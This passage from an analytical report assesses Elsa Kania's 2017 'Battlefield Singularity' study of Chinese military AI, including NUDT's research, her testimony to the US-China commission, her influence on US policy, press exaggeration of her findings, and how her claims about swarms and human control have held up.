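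*"AI Weapons" in Chinese Military Innovation*, Kania's April 2020 paper for the Brookings Institution, names NUDT's Key Laboratory of Precision Guidance and Automatic Target Recognition but attributes no brain-computer, swarm or robotics research to the university. Automatic target recognition is software that picks out targets such as ships and vehicles in radar or camera data. A missile can use it near the end of its flight, when there may be no time or radio link for a person to help.

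Target recognition brings NUDT closer to autonomous weapons than the brain-computer research does. The PLA's 2011 dictionary defined an "AI weapon" as one that uses AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy targets automatically, and target recognition covers the second of these steps. Yet Kania describes the laboratory in a single sentence, with no endnote and no results. She also notes that Chinese work on target recognition for missiles predates the recent worry about autonomous weapons, and that she had found no direct evidence that the PLA had formally fielded a weapon fully matching the definition.

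In *Minds at War*, Kania suggests that Yang Xuejun's move from NUDT to the Academy of Military Science may have reflected the academy's rise above NUDT. Yang, a supercomputing and AI specialist who had led the university, became head of the academy in July 2017. The PLA's reforms had put the academy in charge of military research, and it had opened new institutes for AI and unmanned systems.

The table lists the main technical claims and the sources that Kania gives for them.

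| Claim about NUDT | Where Kania makes it | Her source | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some units received Liu Zhong's command system by December 2015 | 2017 report | State-media profiles | Fair for a trial, weak for the use of AI |
| NUDT entered ground-vehicle contests in 2010 and 2016 | 2017 report | Organizer's website and military news | Strong for entry, none on performance |
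| NUDT engineers worked on human supervision of drones | 2017 report | 2010 journal article and 2016 patent | Strong for research, none for military use |
| The Computer Science Institute bought a deep-learning workstation | 2017 report | None given | Plausible but minor |
| Hu Dewen's team used EEG to control robots and vehicles | *Minds at War* | Military news article from 2015 | Fair for a research program, weak on performance |
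| NUDT co-sponsored a brain-computer contest | *Minds at War* | Contest document | Strong for sponsorship only |
| An NUDT laboratory studies automatic target recognition | 2020 Brookings paper | None given beyond the laboratory's name | Fair for the subject, none on results |

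## How did US policy analysis use the report, and how well has it held up?

A US Air Force institute circulated *Battlefield Singularity*, and a commission that advises Congress heard from Kania both before and after it appeared. Policies that exist because of the report are much harder to find. Many of its recommendations were already popular in Washington in 2017, and the US government had restricted exports to NUDT more than two years before the report appeared.

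### What Kania recommended

Kania addressed her recommendations mainly to the Department of Defense, and none of them concerns NUDT specifically. She wanted the department to fund more research on the PLA, for instance through its Office of Net Assessment, which studies long-term military competition. She also wanted war-games between forces with different command cultures. If the Chinese side differs from the American side only in its equipment, the players won't learn much about generals who refuse to delegate.

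Kania also asked for more money for research and education. The Trump administration had proposed cutting the National Science Foundation's funding for intelligent systems by 10 percent, to $175 million. She wanted to reverse this trend, offer more scholarships, and let AI experts work for the government for short periods.

Critics made a reasonable case against spending more, arguing that the military should make better use of what companies had already developed. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2018), a briefing for members of Congress, US technology companies had invested an estimated $20–30 billion in AI in 2016, while the Pentagon's unclassified spending was just over $600 million. But Kania argued that private investors neglect research with no obvious commercial payoff. Her argument is most convincing for methods of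 deceiving or disabling an enemy's AI, which have few civilian customers and which she wanted to make a priority.

Kania advised caution in restricting technology transfer to China. She supported blocking Chinese investments that posed a clear risk and suggested limiting the transfer of specialized machine-learning chips. But she thought it would be difficult, and perhaps impossible, to stop knowledge and people from crossing borders. Even if restrictions fully succeeded, China would still have its own research, and clumsy restrictions could damage American innovation.

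The remaining proposals were about accidents and escalation. Kania wanted the Pentagon to test AI systems thoroughly before using them and to develop "circuit breakers" that could stop a system that malfunctioned. She also recommended "Track 1.5 or 2" talks with China, in which some or all of the participants are not officials. She thought a ban on autonomous weapons was infeasible, so she looked for dangers that all the great powers wanted to avoid, such as a crisis that escalates by accident.

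### Testimony to the China commission

Kania first testified before the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission on February 23, 2017, at its hearing on *China's Advanced Weapons*. The agenda lists her on a panel about counterspace, unmanned and AI weapons. She testified nine months before *Battlefield Singularity* was published, so the testimony was a source for the report and can't be evidence of its influence.

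Much of Kania's (2017) testimony, *Chinese Advances in Unmanned Systems and the Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, is an inventory of Chinese drones. She also asked Congress to support close monitoring of the PLA's progress, if necessary by making the subject a higher intelligence priority, and to keep funding the research behind the Third Offset. Both requests reappear, more fully developed, in the November report.

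Kania's February testimony already included the passage on Liu Zhong's command software at NUDT, but there she wrote that the system had reportedly been "formally equipped to units". In the November report she wrote only that some units had received it on at least an experimental basis. The testimony also names the project, the Joint Operations Command and Control Advanced Concepts Demonstration System. Engineers usually build a demonstration system to show that an idea works, so the name fits the later, more cautious wording better. In the testimony she also attributes Zhu Qichao's article to academics at "NDU", the National Defense University, although Zhu worked at NUDT, so commissioners could easily have missed NUDT's part in the debate about doctrine.

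Kania returned on June 7, 2019, for a hearing on technology, trade and military-civil fusion, alongside two colleagues from CSET, the Georgetown research center. Helen Toner recommended immigration reform, which resembles Kania's earlier advice to compete for foreign talent. Jeffrey Ding emphasized the American advantage in foundational AI and China's relative success with business applications.

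The commission published its annual report that November. According to TechNode's (2019) summary, the commission wrote that Chinese strategists saw AI as a "breakout technology" that could help them exploit US vulnerabilities, and that the breadth and opacity of military-civil fusion worried the United States. Kania had written about both subjects and had just testified, so she may well have influenced the commission. But she had put somewhat more weight on the PLA's hope of overtaking the United States.

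### Circulation in the government

The China Aerospace Studies Institute, the US Air Force's research center on Chinese air and space power, reprinted Kania's executive summary almost word for word on its website and linked to the full report. This is the clearest evidence that people in the US government used *Battlefield Singularity*. The institute added no analysis, and NUDT does not appear on the page.

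The reprint shows that the institute thought the report was worth reading, but an officer who read only the web page would have seen the report's conclusions without its caveats. The summary includes the suggestion that the PLA might be less reluctant than the United States to take humans "out of the loop". Kania's warning that the PLA had no apparent formal AI strategy, and that its leaders might disagree, is in a footnote to the introduction.

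The Congressional Research Service briefing came out five months after Kania's report. According to its summary, China was focusing mainly on faster and better-informed decisions and on several types of autonomous vehicles, which closely matches Kania's emphasis on command support and unmanned systems. However, both the briefing and Paul Scharre's preface to Kania's report begin with the State Council's plan and Vladimir Putin's remark about ruling the world. Because the two documents draw on the same public events, their similar conclusions are weak evidence that Kania's report influenced the briefing.

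Congress was also worried about Chinese technologies other than AI. At a hearing on China's emerging technologies, a member of the House Armed Services Committee said the committee had already reviewed Chinese cyber capabilities, hypersonic weapons and directed energy. Members who had spent time on those subjects already knew that China was a technological competitor, but Kania could tell them much more about what PLA officers were writing.

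### Policies with earlier origins

The reform of investment screening, for example, matches the report but did not come from it. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) reviews foreign purchases of American companies for security risks. In September 2017 President Trump followed its recommendation and blocked a Chinese firm from buying the chipmaker Lattice Semiconductor. Senator John Cornyn introduced a bill to strengthen the committee on November 8, 2017. When Kania's report appeared on November 28, she described the reforms as "proposed". The bill became law in August 2018, and her report gave its supporters at most another argument.

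"Battlefield Singularity," published in 2017, could not have prompted the US restriction on NUDT. The Commerce Department put the university on its Entity List in February 2015, citing the Tianhe supercomputers, which it believed were being used in nuclear weapons work. American companies then needed a license to sell NUDT the products the rules covered. The decision did not concern swarms, command software or brain-computer interfaces.

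Kania's suggestion about chips looks more farsighted. In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China as a whole. The restrictions show that she had identified a practical point of control. They don't show that officials were following her advice, because five years had passed and many other people had argued for controls by then.

Kania had recommended unofficial or semi-official dialogue, but the Pentagon later raised a concern very close to hers in official defense talks. Gregory Allen (2023), a former official at the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, told the China commission that he had represented the department at talks with the PLA in 2021 and gave a presentation on reducing the risk of unintended engagements and escalation from military AI.

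### What the press added

Journalists made the report sound more dramatic. TNW's *China inches toward AI supremacy as US continues to ignore science* (2017) said that, according to the analysis, the American lead would last another five years "before vanishing".

Kania makes no such forecast in her executive summary, her comparison of the two countries or her conclusion. She writes that the United States might keep an edge "for the time being" but seemed unlikely to keep a decisive advantage in the long term. A country can lose a decisive advantage and still be ahead. She also calls the course of the competition uncertain, and one of her closing questions is when China's military AI would be reliable enough to use in a conflict. She would be unlikely to ask this if she had already predicted when China would catch up.

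Still, the alarm in the press had a precedent in Kania's own February 2017 *National Interest* article, which is listed in an endnote to her report and titled "China May Soon Surpass America on the Artificial Intelligence Battlefield". Editors often write headlines, so the wording may not have been hers, but a hasty reader could easily have turned "may soon" into a specific number of years.

TNW also shortened the recommendations. It kept Kania's advice on competing, listing technology transfer, research funding and talent as the three "keys to success", but left out her advice on preventing a disaster by testing AI systems and holding talks with China. The article does not mention NUDT.

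### Did the report feed an arms race?

Critics of such research worry that analysts present Chinese aspirations as capabilities. In their account, a PLA officer writes about weapons he would like, an American analyst translates the article, and someone in Washington cites it as a reason to spend more. PLA officers then cite the American spending. Ding made part of this criticism at the 2019 hearing, complaining that China had been "hyped as an AI superpower" about to overtake the United States (Air Force Times, 2019).

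Kania's evidence suggests that this loop is real, at least on the Chinese side. In her 2017 testimony, she described PLA strategists who had read about the Third Offset and feared a US "technological surprise attack". The Third Offset was largely a set of aspirations, so these strategists were reacting to American plans in the way critics fear Americans react to Chinese ones.

Kania has a good defense against the charge that she ignored the danger. She admitted the limits of her evidence, warned that competition in AI could produce "destabilizing arms race dynamics", and proposed testing and dialogue to reduce that risk. In 2018 she also published an article in *Defense One* titled "The Pursuit of AI Is More Than an Arms Race". This was a change of emphasis from her March 2017 article in the *National Interest*, which was headlined "The Next U.S.-China Arms Race: Artificial Intelligence?"

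The defense is weaker for her claim that China had become a "true peer competitor" and that the US military must recognize the PLA as one. Her best evidence of Chinese strength in AI was civilian. China had published more papers on deep learning than the United States since 2014, and Chinese teams had dominated a leading image-recognition contest in 2016 and 2017. She admitted that quantity did not prove quality. She also cited LinkedIn data showing 850,000 filled AI positions in the United States and only 50,000 in China, although LinkedIn, an American site, probably misses many Chinese workers.

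None of this shows that the *PLA* was a peer in AI. That conclusion depends on military-civil fusion bringing Baidu's research into PLA units, and Kania herself listed serious obstacles to fusion. "Potential peer" would have fit her evidence much better.

### Military-civil fusion

Later procurement research supports Kania's belief that the PLA would reach beyond state defense companies. Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy examined 343 public AI-related contracts from 2020 for CSET's *Harnessed Lightning* (2021). Most of the suppliers were private companies, and the researchers estimated that the PLA was spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. A 2025 CSET study, *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, covered 2,857 contract notices from 2023 and 2024. State-owned defense firms and research institutes were still the leading suppliers, but many smaller private companies and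 civilian universities also won contracts.

Contract records are better evidence than anything Kania had in 2017, because they show that a military buyer chose a supplier. They still don't show that the product worked or that troops used it, and public notices leave out secret purchases. In a report quoted by DefenseScoop journalist Easley, Pentagon officials similarly wrote that Chinese defense organizations had held AI competitions and used public purchasing platforms to get access to civilian technology.

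The contrast with the United States may be smaller than Kania suggested, however. The Strategy Bridge's August 2019 article *In Military-Civil Fusion, China is Learning Lessons from the United States* presents the policy as partly an attempt to learn from American practice. It also says fusion extends to logistics, personnel and mobilization for war. There may never be a single answer to whether fusion "works", because a program this broad can succeed at buying drones from startups and fail elsewhere.

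### Command support and swarms

Kania was right that the PLA would keep pursuing AI for command. But command and control accounted for only a small share of the contracts in *Harnessed Lightning*, while autonomous vehicles made up about a third. This is consistent with her account, since she had listed command support last, but it suggests that PLA authors' enthusiasm is a poor guide to what the PLA buys first. Command software may be cheaper than vehicles, or more likely to be secret, so the number of public contracts could understate its importance.

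CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, which draws on dozens of Chinese journal articles, found that PLA experts themselves were seriously worried about poor military data, weak networks and sensors, and the difficulty of testing AI systems. A command system needs good data, networks, sensors and testing all at once. Kania's 2017 report had already identified the shortage of data, and that part has held up very well. The experts' doubts don't prove that the projects will fail, because experts who want funding have a reason to describe unsolved problems.

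Kania was right about the direction of the PLA's work on swarms. Its purchases of autonomous vehicles show that its interest went beyond museum exhibits and airshow demonstrations. The most important military question is still open, because the contracts don't show whether the vehicles work as swarms or would get through a carrier's defenses. Some analysts recommend preparing for the threat. Cheung's later testimony to the China commission, *The PRC's Robotics Industry*, called for countermeasures against drone swarms and a dedicated agency for open-source intelligence. The agency would be a more ambitious version of Kania's first recommendation.

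According to the Pentagon report that Easley quotes, the PLA expects to field a range of "algorithmic warfare" capabilities by 2030. This is more specific than anything in *Battlefield Singularity*, but it is still only an expectation. Stokes (2024), in *Military Artificial Intelligence, the People’s Liberation Army, and U.S.-China Strategic Competition*, warned the China commission that China's military uses of AI were "still shrouded in secrecy". Nouwens had the same difficulty a year later. Better research has revealed much more about what the PLA buys than about how well its units can fight with AI.

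### Would the PLA remove humans?

Kania's suggestion that the PLA might be more willing than the US military to take humans out of the loop has the weakest support. The experts in the *Roadblocks* study worried about whether AI systems could be trusted, which is a reason to keep people involved. The Pentagon's phrase for the PLA's future systems, "different levels of human-machine integration", could describe almost any amount of human control.

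The American side of the comparison is also unclear. Kania cited US officials who promised to keep humans in charge of lethal force, along with a 2012 Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons. But the directive required "appropriate" human judgment and did not ban weapons that choose their own targets. Kania herself expected the American commitment to come under pressure if China or Russia accepted fewer limits. To show that the PLA was *more* willing, she would have needed to compare what the two militaries allow similar weapons to do, but she had mostly articles and official statements.

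In November 2024 Xi Jinping and President Biden agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Kania had hoped the great powers could build on this kind of shared aversion. The agreement covers only nuclear weapons, so either side could let a drone swarm or a missile-defense system fire on its own without breaking it.
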